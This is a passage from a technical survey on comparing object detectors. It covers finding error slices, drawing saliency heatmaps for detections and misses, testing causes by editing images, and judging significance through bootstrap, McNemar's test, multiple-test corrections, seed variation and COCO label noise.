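GH-ESD also produced a much shorter list than HiBug2. It returned 102 hypotheses, of which 74% matched a known slice, and the list covered 90% of the known slices. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and covered 71%. An analyst using HiBug2 would have to read through more than 2,300 unmatched slices. Gemini both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the matches, so its judgments may be biased towards their wording.

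Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to scoring individual regions. They criticise VISLIX and HiBug2 for measuring errors over whole images, where one missed face can go unnoticed among several that the detector found. For faces partly hidden by objects, scoring each region raised precision@10 from 0.60 to 0.80. The criticism seems to apply less to VISLIX, which clusters individual misses and false positives.

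GESD replaces every error outside the known slices with a correct result, which makes the slices easier to find than in a real search, where unrelated errors are also present. It also pools errors from several models, so it does not test whether a method can find differences between two detectors.

Most of GH-ESD's success came from hypotheses about failures that the language model could suggest without seeing the images. Those hypotheses alone reached a precision@10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for hypotheses drawn from the images. The method may therefore do worse on unusual problems specific to one dataset.

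### When the description is wrong

A method can also pick the right objects and describe them wrongly. One known slice in GESD contains bicycles seen from the front or back while someone rides or pushes them. GH-ESD's best match was "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and eight of its top ten picks were correct. A rider hides much of a bicycle seen from the front, so both descriptions fit the pictures, but they suggest different remedies. For missed people inside cars, GH-ESD's match was "out of focus person", and nine of its ten picks were correct.

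Individual tags can be wrong too, which matters most in small slices. Chen and colleagues argue that a few mistakes hardly change a slice's average, and this is reasonable for large slices. But if each tag is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all three tags are right for only 73% of objects. In a slice of ten, replacing two missed objects (IoU 0) with two perfectly detected ones (IoU 1) raises the average by 0.2, enough that the slice no longer counts as an error slice. The mistakes may not be random, because a distant, blurred car is hard for both the tagging model and the detector.

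Small slices can also look bad by chance. Suppose a detector finds 70% of all cars, and someone randomly divides the cars into slices of ten. In about 15% of those slices, the detector will find half the cars or fewer, which puts recall at least 0.2 below average. With 50 cars per slice, this happens only about 0.2% of the time. A search through thousands of combinations will therefore turn up many false leads unless it requires larger slices or corrects for the number of tests.

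A simple way to check a slice is to measure AP on new images. Yu and colleagues searched for slices in one set of images, trained a small classifier to recognise members of each slice, and measured AP on a separate test set. The low AP at night therefore can't be due just to selecting images on which the detector happened to do badly.

### Searching for differences between two detectors

All four methods search for the errors of one model at a time. If darkness is hard for every detector, it will come near the top of every list and reveal little about how two detectors differ. An analyst could instead search for slices with many exclusive finds. This is an extension that none of the four papers tests, but it requires only small changes:

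1. Sort the ground-truth objects into the four sets from Differences in Detection.
2. Tag or embed every object, including those that both detectors found.
3. For each slice $S$, compute the share of its objects that only detector 1 found, and do the same for detector 2:

$$e_1(S) = \frac{|\text{only}_1 \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad e_2(S) = \frac{|\text{only}_2 \cap S|}{|S|}$$

4. Rank the slices by how far each share exceeds the same detector's share over the whole dataset.
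5. Recompute the shares for the top slices on new images.

Of all cars, 20% are found only by detector A and another 20% only by detector B. Among front views, 36% are found only by A and 4% only by B, and among side views these figures are reversed. If the tags include "front view" and "side view", both slices will show a clear difference between the detectors.

Ranking the two shares separately is better than ranking their difference. If each detector finds 30% of a slice's objects that the other misses, the difference is zero even though the detectors disagree on 60% of the objects. Such a slice probably mixes two groups that another tag could separate.

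HiBug2 would need the fewest changes. Its tags and combinations depend only on the dataset, so an analyst could compute them once and reuse them for every pair of detectors. For MCSD, the analyst could use one embedding per object and set $l_i$ to 1 if only detector 1 found the object and to 0 otherwise. MCSD would then look for a compact group of objects that only detector 1 found. GH-ESD would test whether such objects become more common as the matching score rises.

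VISLIX would need a larger change because it clusters only errors. If it clustered only the exclusive finds (objects that only one detector finds), the clusters would partly reflect which scenes are common in the dataset. If most images show city streets, most exclusive finds will come from city streets too. Clustering all the objects and then comparing the shares of exclusive finds within each cluster would avoid this.

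## Why does one detector find an object that another misses?

A slice such as "side view" shows where detector A fails, but not why. The detector may rely on headlights, or it may confuse the long side of a car with the fence behind it. To look for the cause, an analyst can draw a heatmap over the image, with bright areas marking the parts that contributed most to a particular detection. The heatmap only suggests a cause, so the analyst then has to change the bright part of the image and run the detector again to test it.

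### How ODAM draws a heatmap

A detector's backbone turns the image into feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly one feature is present at each position. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, estimate how much each of these numbers contributed to a detection:

1. Choose one output $Y$ of one detection, such as the confidence that the box contains a car.
2. For every position in every feature map $A^k$, compute the gradient, which is the rate at which $Y$ would change if that number increased slightly.
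3. Blur the gradients, because they are noisy. The width of the blur depends on the size of the detected object.
4. Multiply each blurred gradient by the number at the same position in the feature map, and add up the results over all the features.
5. Set negative totals to zero.

As a formula, the heatmap is

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \Phi\!\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\right) \circ A^k\right)$$

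where $\Phi$ is the blur, $\circ$ multiplies the two grids position by position, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose there are two features, with values of 4 and 2 at some position and blurred gradients of 0.5 and −0.3. The total there is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the position is bright.

$Y$ can also be the coordinate of one side of the box. To explain a whole detection, Zhao and Chan compute five maps, one for the class and one for each side, and keep the highest value at each position.

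Grad-CAM, an older method for image classifiers, gives each feature a single weight for the whole image. In a photograph of a crowd, it therefore highlights everyone, even when it is meant to explain the box around one person. ODAM's weights vary by position, so it can separate one person from another.

### Masking the image instead

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which needs only the detector's output. It hides random parts of the image and checks whether the detection survives:

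1. Generate about 5,000 random masks, each of which hides roughly half the image.
2. Run the detector on every masked image.
3. In each result, find the box most similar to the detection in question, and use its similarity as the mask's weight.
4. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them up. Areas that were usually visible when the detection survived become bright.

The similarity between the target detection $t$ and a box $j$ is

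$$s(t,j) = \mathrm{IoU}(t,j) \times \cos(P_t, P_j) \times O_j$$

Here $P_t$ and $P_j$ are the two lists of class probabilities, and the cosine measures how alike they are. The term $O_j$ is the detector's estimate that the box contains any object, and D-RISE omits it for detectors that don't output it. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a class similarity of 0.9 would give its mask a weight of 0.72.

D-RISE is slow. It took Petsiuk and colleagues about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, although one run covers every detection in the image. ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, but it needs access to the detector's internal values. For transformer-based detectors, *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) avoids both gradients and masking by reading the map from attention weights the detector already computes.

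### How good are the maps?

Zhao and Chan tested ODAM on COCO with the detector FCOS. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with random values, starting with the brightest areas of ODAM's heat map, and measured how fast the detector's confidence fell. In the insertion test, they added pixels to an empty image in the same order. The other rows of the table show where the heat map is bright.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
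|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 92.79 | 73.35 | 72.68 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 36.78 | 43.35 | 50.33 |
| Brightest point is inside the object's box | 26.7% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| Share of brightness inside the object's box | 20.7% | 17.4% | 73.1% |
| Share of brightness on objects that falls on the wrong ones | 77.0% | 71.0% | 34.8% |

People were also asked to guess from a heatmap which person in a crowd the detector had found. They guessed right 94% of the time with ODAM and 61% with D-RISE. This test puts D-RISE at a disadvantage because the crowd images contain only one class, so class similarity carries little information.

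ODAM's lead is largest on measures that favor maps concentrated on the object, and very small on the deletion measure. But a detector may use the object's surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues found that YOLOv3's maps for sinks were often bright above the box, where the tap is. A map that correctly showed this would score badly on measures of brightness inside the box. Zhao and Chan acknowledge a trade-off between separating objects and showing the effect of context.

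These tests also used only boxes that fitted very well, with an IoU above 0.9, so the scores are weak evidence about maps for the loose or low-confidence boxes that matter when a detector misses an object.

### Comparing two detectors on one object

Theodoridis and colleagues apply ODAM to exclusive finds. Someone who browses images by eye will tend to pick striking cases, or cases that fit a theory they already have, while a random sample of exclusive finds represents the differences that affect recall. The comparison works like this:

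1. Pick an exclusive find at random.
2. Draw the heatmap for the box that matched it.
3. Find the other detector's nearest candidate. Theodoridis and colleagues use the wrong box that TIDE would correct to match the object.
4. Draw the heatmap for that candidate, using the same output. If the candidate has the label "truck", the analyst can still map its score for "car".
5. Look for areas that are bright in only one of the maps.

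One pair of maps comes from the objects that ViTDet missed, and another comes from the experiment with noisy images. Both pairs are only illustrations, and the maps were not tested to see whether they identify the cause.

Differences between the maps are hard to interpret because maps from two detectors differ even when both find the object. Zhao and Chan saw this even when all the detectors were highly confident. *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map* (Xia, Zhao and Chan, 2025) found that maps for Faster R-CNN were rectangular and stayed inside the box, while those for the transformer DETR were sparse and followed the object's edges. In a picture of a rider, FCOS and DETR used the rider's legs mainly to detect the person, whereas Faster R-CNN used them equally to detect the person and the horse.

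An analyst should therefore draw the same pair of maps for some objects that both detectors find. If DETR's maps are sparse for those objects too, a sparse map for a missed car doesn't explain the miss. Brightness can also mislead, because Xia and colleagues, like many others, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. A very weak response can then look as bright as a strong one, so it helps to print each map's original maximum beside it.

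### What can a map of a missed object refer to?

A missed object has no correct detection to explain, so the analyst has to choose something else to explain. The best choice depends on where in its processing the detector lost the object. The rows below follow the causes that Miller and colleagues identified in Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

| Why the detector missed the object | What to map |
|---|---|
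| No proposal fitted it | The nearest loose box, or the annotator's box with D-RISE |
| The regressor spoiled a good proposal | The coordinates of the sides that moved |
| The classifier took it for background | The low score for the correct class on a box that fits |
| The classifier chose another class | The scores for both classes on that box |
| A worse, more confident box replaced a good one | Both boxes |

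When the classifier labels an object as background, the detector still has a fitting box internally that it leaves out of its output, and an analyst can make a saliency map for that box. The toolkit *DExT* (2022) does this for the internal box closest to the missed object. For one missed motorcycle, the map highlighted the tank and the right throttle, so the detector had responded to parts of the motorcycle but still did not report it.

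D-RISE can use the annotator's box as its target, so it works even when the detector has no candidate for the object. Petsiuk and colleagues show an example in which a detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that a bright area on a missed object means the detector picked up useful features but lost the object later, while a map with no relevant bright area means it never recognised the object.

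When a detector gives a box the wrong class or a poor fit, researchers can subtract the saliency map for the correct answer from the map for the detector's answer. In one case, the difference suggested that the surroundings had made a detector label a television as a microwave. In another, it suggested that an umbrella's handle had made the box too long.

### Do the maps depend on what the detector has learned?

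A heatmap can look convincing even if it barely depends on what the detector has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by replacing the detector's weights with random numbers in stages, starting from the last layers. A detector with random weights cannot recognise anything, so its heatmap should change completely.

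They tested two gradient-based methods, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without extra smoothing. They scored the changes by eye out of 7 on 15 COCO images, using criteria such as whether the map still traced edges. Smoothing did not change the scores.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
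| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern with Faster R-CNN even when every weight was random. If an analyst used this method to compare Faster R-CNN with EfficientDet-D0, the saliency maps could differ because of the checkerboard rather than anything in the image.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of a map depends more on the detector than on the method, but the evidence is thin. The paper says that every combination of detector and method passes the first check, because every map changed somewhat, but elsewhere says that Faster R-CNN fails. The second check, which compared a normal detector with one trained on random labels, covered only a version of SSD.

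The study did not include ODAM or D-RISE. In similar checks by their developers, random weights ruined the maps, but the check is worth repeating for each detector in a comparison. A map that passes may still highlight something that had no effect on the result.

### Changing the image to test the cause

To create a case with a known cause, Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box in COCO and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. When they later moved the dot onto the background, the detector could report a hydrant that wasn't there. D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot in these false detections, but the proof that the dot caused them came from moving it.

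Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) made such changes on a large scale in *ContextShift*. In one experiment, they took COCO images with a single object and replaced the background with a different real scene with no detectable objects. The table compares the results with those on the original images. The last two columns are based only on boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25.

| Detector | AP50 kept | Misses | False positives |
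|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26M | 93% | +159% | −48% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −42% |
| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | −33% |
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −61% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | −53% |

Faster R-CNN kept more of its AP50 than Deformable DETR, but its misses rose by a much larger percentage. Each percentage is relative to the detector's own misses on the original images, so a detector that missed few objects at first can show a large rise after missing only a few more.

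Most of the new misses seem to come from missing boxes rather than lower confidence. On the backgrounds where the object was least typical, the share of objects with a fitting box at any confidence fell by 22.5%. Where a fitting box existed both before and after the change, its confidence fell by only 3.3% on average. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the objects, and many of the others would have no fitting box to draw a heatmap for.

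Zlotnikov and colleagues also changed the object while keeping the background the same. Rotating the object within the picture raised misses by 62% to 147%, depending on the detector, and shrinking it raised them by 41% to 168%. Enlarging it lowered misses by 5% to 12%, so an edit can also help a detector find an object it had missed.

Pasting an object onto a new background can leave visible traces, which might themselves cause misses. The results held when the method of blending the edges changed. A similar but weaker pattern appeared in unedited photographs, where detectors missed 29% to 66% more of the objects in the least typical scenes than of those in moderately typical ones.

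Blacking out part of an image makes it unlike anything in the training data, so a detector may fail because of the black patch itself. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make more natural edits. It tested a YOLOv9 detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs, using 44 images in which the detector had found seals.

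Replacing the seals with ice or water removed the detections in 36 of the 44 images. Keeping the seals and changing the background removed detections in only 42 of 660 images (6.4%), although this rate rose to 31.8% on beaches. The detector therefore relied mostly on the seals themselves.

Generated edits can fail or give inconsistent results, so one edit of one image is weak evidence. When the researchers tried to replace the seals with boats, only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a plausible boat. The detector still reported a seal in half of those, and two similar-looking boats could give opposite results.

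### Testing an explanation for two detectors

None of these experiments started from objects that only one detector found, but the same edits would work on such objects. Detector B alone finds 18 of the 50 cars in side view. If the heatmaps suggest that A confuses these cars with the fences behind them, the analyst could replace each fence with open road and run both detectors again.

The analyst also needs a control edit, because some of A's boxes may score so close to the threshold that any change to the image pushes them above it. The control could alter an equally large area elsewhere, such as the sky. If A finds 9 of the 18 cars after the fence is removed but only 2 after the sky is changed, the fence probably explains about 7 of the misses. If A finds about as many cars after either edit, the cause inferred from the heatmaps was wrong.

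If B's maps highlight the wheels, the analyst can also hide the wheels in one copy of each image and an equal area of the doors in another. B relies on the wheels if it misses many more cars with the wheels hidden than with the doors hidden.

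## Which differences are real, and which are noise or labelling error?

When only one detector finds an object, the difference may be an accident that would disappear with other test images, another training run or more careful labels. Each possibility needs its own check. Retraining both detectors, for example, does not show whether a result would hold on other images, and it cannot correct a wrong label.

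### Would the difference hold on other images?

The test images are a sample of all the images a detector might meet. To estimate how much a comparison depends on that sample, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Significance of Performance Differences on the PASCAL VOC Challenges*, use a paired bootstrap. For a test set of $n$ images, it works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ images at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some images come up several times and others not at all.
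2. Compute both detectors' AP on the drawn images and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

If the interval does not include zero, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. The COCO code matches each image separately, so the analyst does not have to repeat the matching for each resample. However, an image drawn twice in a resample has to count as two images.

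Pairing matters because some images are easier than others for both detectors. Suppose one detector finds 70 of 100 cars, each in its own image, and another finds the same 70 plus six more. Separate 95% intervals for their recalls overlap, running from about 61% to 79% and from 68% to 84%. But when both detectors are scored on the same resampled images, the second never does worse, and the 95% interval for the difference in recall runs from about 2 to 11 percentage points.

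The procedure resamples images rather than objects for two reasons. AP includes false positives, which belong to an image but not to any object. Objects in the same image also share its lighting, weather and camera angle, so 20 cars in one foggy car park provide less evidence than 20 cars in 20 photographs. If each image contains five cars and the results within an image have a correlation of 0.3, the correct interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the one from resampling cars. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so resampling whole clips is safer for video.

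*SPARC* (2026), a study of matching images with captions, also resamples whole images, each with all its captions and regions. It warns that the standard bootstrap function in SciPy, a Python library, does not infer this grouping from a flat list of results.

Everingham and colleagues used resampling to compare entries in the 2012 PASCAL VOC detection contest, and often found no statistically significant difference between the best entry for a class and one other entry. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) used the same kind of resampling on a much larger test set and found that the winner's lead over the runner-up was significant every year, even at the 99.9% level. With enough images, a lead can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

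### McNemar's test

There is a quicker test for exclusive finds, which McNemar introduced in 1947:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|\text{only}_1| - |\text{only}_2|)^2}{|\text{only}_1| + |\text{only}_2|}$$

If two detectors have the same underlying recall, each exclusive find is equally likely to belong to either one, like a coin toss. The statistic then exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Detectors A and B, which favour front views and side views respectively, give these results:

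| Cars | Only A finds | Only B finds | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Front view | 18 | 2 | 12.8 |
| Side view | 2 | 18 | 12.8 |

The test compares recalls, so the 0 in the top row means only that A and B find equally many cars. Within each view, the test statistic is far above the threshold of 3.84. The analyst can test directly whether the better detector depends on the view by running an ordinary chi-squared test on the four counts for front and side views. This gives 25.6, which is also well above 3.84.

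With 20 exclusive finds, a split of 15 to 5 would also be significant, but 14 to 6 would not. The formula becomes unreliable below 20, where *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, switches to exact coin-toss probabilities.

The usual exact version is too conservative, though. In the simulations in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, its false positive rate was barely above 3%, even with 100 pairs, when the target was 5%. The mid-p variant, which gives the observed split half its usual weight, came closer to 5%. The formula above also came closer, but its rate sometimes slightly exceeded 5%.

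McNemar's test assumes that the objects are independent, which fails when several are in the same image. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* had the same problem with questionnaires, because each patient and relative answered several questions. It used an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues. For detection, with $K$ images, the adjusted statistic is

$$\chi^2_v = \frac{\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} (b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left((b_k - c_k)/n_k\right)^2}$$

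where image $k$ contains $n_k$ objects, of which only the first detector finds $b_k$ and only the second finds $c_k$. If every car has its own image, this is the same as the original test, and the front views still give 12.8.

Now suppose the 50 front-view cars come from ten images with five cars each. The 18 cars that only A finds are in four of the images (5, 5, 4 and 4), and the two that only B finds are together in a fifth. The adjusted statistic is then 3.0, which is below the threshold, so A's advantage could come from a few unusual scenes. The approximation is also rough with so few images, so the analyst would do better to collect more.

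### Testing many slices

Slice discovery can produce thousands of groups to test. If two detectors do not differ on any of 100 slices, the test statistic will still exceed 3.84 on about five of them by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 100 slices, the threshold rises from 3.84 to about 12.1, so 12.8 is still significant. With 1,000 slices, it rises to about 16.4, and 12.8 is no longer significant. An analyst who decided in advance to test only front and side views can therefore rely on weaker evidence than one who found the same two slices by searching.

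Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Holm's method compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It also suits comparisons of several detectors. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* uses it to compare five language models on the same 100 questions, first running Cochran's Q, a test for any difference among all five, and then McNemar's test on pairs of models with Holm's correction.

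Both corrections require the number of tests in advance, which is awkward if the analyst keeps adding slices. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses alpha-investing instead. The analyst starts with a budget of allowable error, spends part of it on each test, and earns some back with each significant result. This aims to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction, such as 5%, of the expected number of discoveries. Since the budget can run out, the paper's program tests the largest slices with the largest differences first.

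### Can the training seed explain the difference?

Training a detector involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. A number called the seed determines these choices. Training the same detector with another seed gives a slightly different model with a slightly different score.

Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, measured how much this matters on a small dataset. It has 3,288 images and six diseases, with 328 images for testing. Wang first trained five configurations once each:

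| Detector | Image size (pixels) | AP50 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n | 640 | 83.57% | 51.59% |
| YOLO11s | 640 | 84.93% | 51.68% |
| YOLO11n | 960 | 84.59% | 51.30% |
| RT-DETR-l | 640 | 84.27% | 52.20% |
| RF-DETR-Nano | 384 | 85.11% | 52.30% |

The AP50 scores span 1.54 points, although the largest model has about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest. Wang trained the first configuration with four more seeds, and its AP50 had a standard deviation of 0.69 points over the five runs. Five runs of one configuration would typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, or 1.6 points, so seed variation alone could explain the full spread in the table.

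The run in the table was also the best of the five for YOLO11n at 640 pixels, 1.08 points above the five-run mean. The scoring software mattered almost as much. For the same trained model, the detector's own software gave an AP50 of 84.5% and the COCO code gave 83.57%.

Higher resolution did seem to help with small objects. Wang trained YOLO11n with five seeds at each of the two resolutions and compared the averages:

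| Metric | 640 pixels | 960 pixels | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP50 | 82.49% | 83.70% | +1.20 | 0.055 |
| mAP | 50.76% | 50.55% | −0.21 | 0.731 |
| AP, small objects | 16.63% | 17.98% | +1.35 | 0.018 |
| AP, medium objects | 36.61% | 41.83% | +5.22 | 0.075 |
| AP, large objects | 58.65% | 58.09% | −0.56 | 0.367 |

Someone who looked only at mAP would see no clear benefit from the extra resolution. But the p-value of 0.731 doesn't prove that mAP stayed the same, because the runs varied so much that the true change could be anywhere from about −1.6 to +1.2 points.

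Wang cautions that the table contains five tests. The result for small objects would not pass a Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.01. Wang argues that small objects were the main outcome from the start because all five configurations had done worst on them. This is reasonable, but the earlier evidence came from the same test images and included a run that was reused in the later comparison. The gain is plausible but needs confirmation on another dataset.

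The largest gain, for medium objects, was not significant because the scores varied so much between runs. The first three seeds at 640 pixels gave a standard deviation of 0.30 points for medium objects, and adding two more seeds raised it to 2.45. An estimate of the noise from three runs can therefore be far too low. Scores for single classes can vary even more. For botrytis, a grey mould with 117 test objects, the gap between the best and worst of five runs was 15.5% of the average AP.

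### How seed variation depends on the dataset

Scores vary much less on large datasets. In *Order Matters* (2026), four detectors trained on COCO with three seeds each had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points of mAP. *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 0.09 points on VisDrone, a set of drone images. It treats differences below 0.15 points between three-run averages as too small to discuss.

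If a configuration's score has standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs, two single runs will differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ about 5% of the time. This threshold is about 1.9 points of AP50 on the grape dataset, but only 0.3 points of mAP on COCO if $\sigma$ is 0.12. The standard deviation also depends on the model. *LUMA* (2026) retrained five models that label every pixel of COCO images. Four had standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.15 points of panoptic quality, and the fifth had 0.89.

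Scores vary most between random seeds when there are very few training examples. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a model to new detection tasks using a handful of examples for each. The standard deviation across three seeds averaged 28% of the mean mAP. On the lacrosse task, the three runs scored 24.1%, 11.0% and 13.2%.

A stable score across seeds doesn't show that a result holds on other images. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for a camera on a rubbish bin with four seeds. Adding hands to the synthetic training images raised AP50 by an average of 3.4 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 19.9. Even this wide interval covers only variation between seeds. The test set had 31 photographs, two of which showed glass, and about 13% of bootstrap resamples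 of these photographs would include neither of the two.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, includes both sources of noise by drawing seeds at random and then drawing images within each chosen seed. It always compares two methods on the same seeds and images.

### How many training runs are enough?

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a protocol for teams that can afford only a few runs:

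1. Choose $k$ seeds, and train both the old and the new model with each one.
2. Subtract the old model's score from the new model's for each seed.
3. Bootstrap the $k$ differences to get a 95% interval for their average. Du uses a version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew.
4. Run a sign-flip test. If the change had no effect, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. The test flips the signs at random and counts how often the average ends up at least as far from zero as the observed one.
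5. Claim an improvement only if the whole interval is above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05.

Using the same seeds for both models helps if their scores tend to rise and fall together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

Using the same random seed for both models is likely to help when they differ only in a training setting. It may do little for two different detector designs, because they have different sets of starting weights.

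Du tested the protocol on image and text classification, not detection, with three seeds. In six comparisons with a changed training method, average gains ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 points, but none was significant under the protocol. An ordinary t-test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 for the two comparisons on text.

The protocol could not have found a significant difference with three seeds. Three differences have only eight possible combinations of signs, and at least two of those are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/8 = 0.25. Du suggests that five or more seeds would be enough to detect moderate effects, but with five the minimum is 2/32, or 0.063. A team therefore needs at least six seeds to be able to pass this test. With fewer, failing it is not evidence that the gain is noise.

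Du also compared identical models trained with the same seeds to check for false alarms. Every difference was exactly zero, so this check could not measure how often noise would pass the test.

### Two runs of one detector as a baseline

Two training runs of one detector can have the same mAP and still find different objects, much as the two ResNet-152 classifiers got different images right. A count of exclusive finds therefore needs a baseline:

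1. Train each design with at least two seeds.
2. Compare the two runs of the same design object by object, and record the share of objects on which they disagree.
3. Compare runs of different designs in the same way.
4. Check how much larger the disagreement between designs is.

A and B disagree on 40 of the 100 cars. If two runs of A disagree on 12 cars and two runs of B on 14, seed variation accounts for about 13 of the 40, and the other 27 probably come from the designs. If two runs of A disagree on 38, the count of 40 is no evidence that the designs differ. The pattern of disagreements could still be evidence if A's lead on front views appears with every pair of seeds.

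More runs also help to identify individual objects on which the designs really differ. Suppose any run of either design has a 50% chance of finding a certain car. With one run of each, there is a 25% chance that A finds the car and B misses it. With three runs of each, the chance that all of A's runs find it and all of B's miss it is only 1 in 64. Objects that pass this stricter test are better choices for heatmaps.

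### How much do labels affect the scores?

Both detectors can be right when the label is wrong. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of COCO's object outlines and found that most outlines were coarse, some objects had no label, and some labels covered several objects, such as a whole bunch of bananas. Annotators sometimes included the plates in a dining table's outline and sometimes left them out. In the validation set, 410 pairs of labels overlapped almost completely, often because an armchair was labelled as both a chair and a couch.

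COCO-ReM is a corrected version of COCO. A segmentation model, SAM, redrew the object outlines. The researchers then checked every outline in the validation set and fixed about 900. They also added missing objects from LVIS, which labels the same images more thoroughly, and 1,056 more that detectors had predicted and a person had approved. The validation set grew from 36,781 objects to 40,689.

All fifty detectors they tested scored higher on the new labels, with a gain of 7.7 points for the best one. Some pairs also changed places. Cascade ViTDet-L beat Mask2Former with a Swin-L backbone on the old labels and lost to it on the new ones, which reward Mask2Former's sharper outlines. The table shows the average AP of four strong detectors at different stages of the correction:

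| Labels | Objects | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 36,781 | 49.6% |
| Outlines redrawn | 36,781 | 57.3% |
| Objects from LVIS added | 41,168 | 55.6% |
| Final COCO-ReM | 40,689 | 55.5% |

Almost all of the change came from the outlines, and mostly at strict IoU thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, scores on the two sets of labels were similar. These scores are for outlines. Box scores probably change less, because a coarse outline can still have an accurate box around it. The new labels may also favour detectors whose outlines resemble SAM's.

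Murrugarra-Llerena and Jung (2025), in *Noise-Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors*, studied boxes. They compared about 166,000 of COCO's boxes with corrected versions and found an average IoU of 0.89, close to what earlier studies had found between two human annotators. From this they estimated how far a detector's true IoU could be from the measured one. If $D$ is the detector's box, $A$ is the annotator's and $T$ is a perfect one, then

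$$|\mathrm{IoU}(D,T) - \mathrm{IoU}(D,A)| \le 1 - \mathrm{IoU}(A,T)$$

For example, if a detection has an IoU of 0.55 with the annotator's box, and that box has an IoU of 0.89 with a perfect box, the detection's true IoU is between 0.44 and 0.66. We therefore can't tell whether it should count as correct at a threshold of 0.5.

They then raised or lowered every IoU by the error expected for an object of that size, and recomputed AP each time. The gap between the higher and lower AP50, averaged over the detectors they tested, was about 1.1 points for large objects, 3.4 for medium ones and 13.5 for small ones. The ranking of detectors could also change. On small objects, YOLOv10-S had a higher ordinary mAP than a version of RepPoints (26.8% against 26.2%), but a lower mAP with the raised IoUs (38.5% against 39.1%).

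These gaps assume that all label errors go in the same direction, whereas real errors partly cancel out, so the gaps are not confidence intervals. The error estimates also come from only five object classes, and the corrected boxes may contain mistakes too.

Small objects are so sensitive because a pixel is a large part of their width. If a box 10 pixels wide and 10 high moves one pixel diagonally, its IoU with the original is 0.68. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels, it is 0.96. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, moved every box on COCO's validation set by one pixel in a random direction. The table shows how much each score fell, first when the annotators' own boxes served as the detections and then for Mask R-CNN:

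| Score | Annotators' boxes | Mask R-CNN's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 23.8% | 8.4% |
| AP50 | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| AP75 | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| mAP, small objects | 41.7% | 23.1% |
| mAP, medium objects | 13.4% | 5.9% |
| mAP, large objects | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Moving the label by one pixel changes the IoU as much as moving the detection by the same amount. Results for objects that only one detector finds are therefore least reliable when the objects are small and the IoU threshold is strict, and most reliable when the objects are large and the threshold is 0.5.

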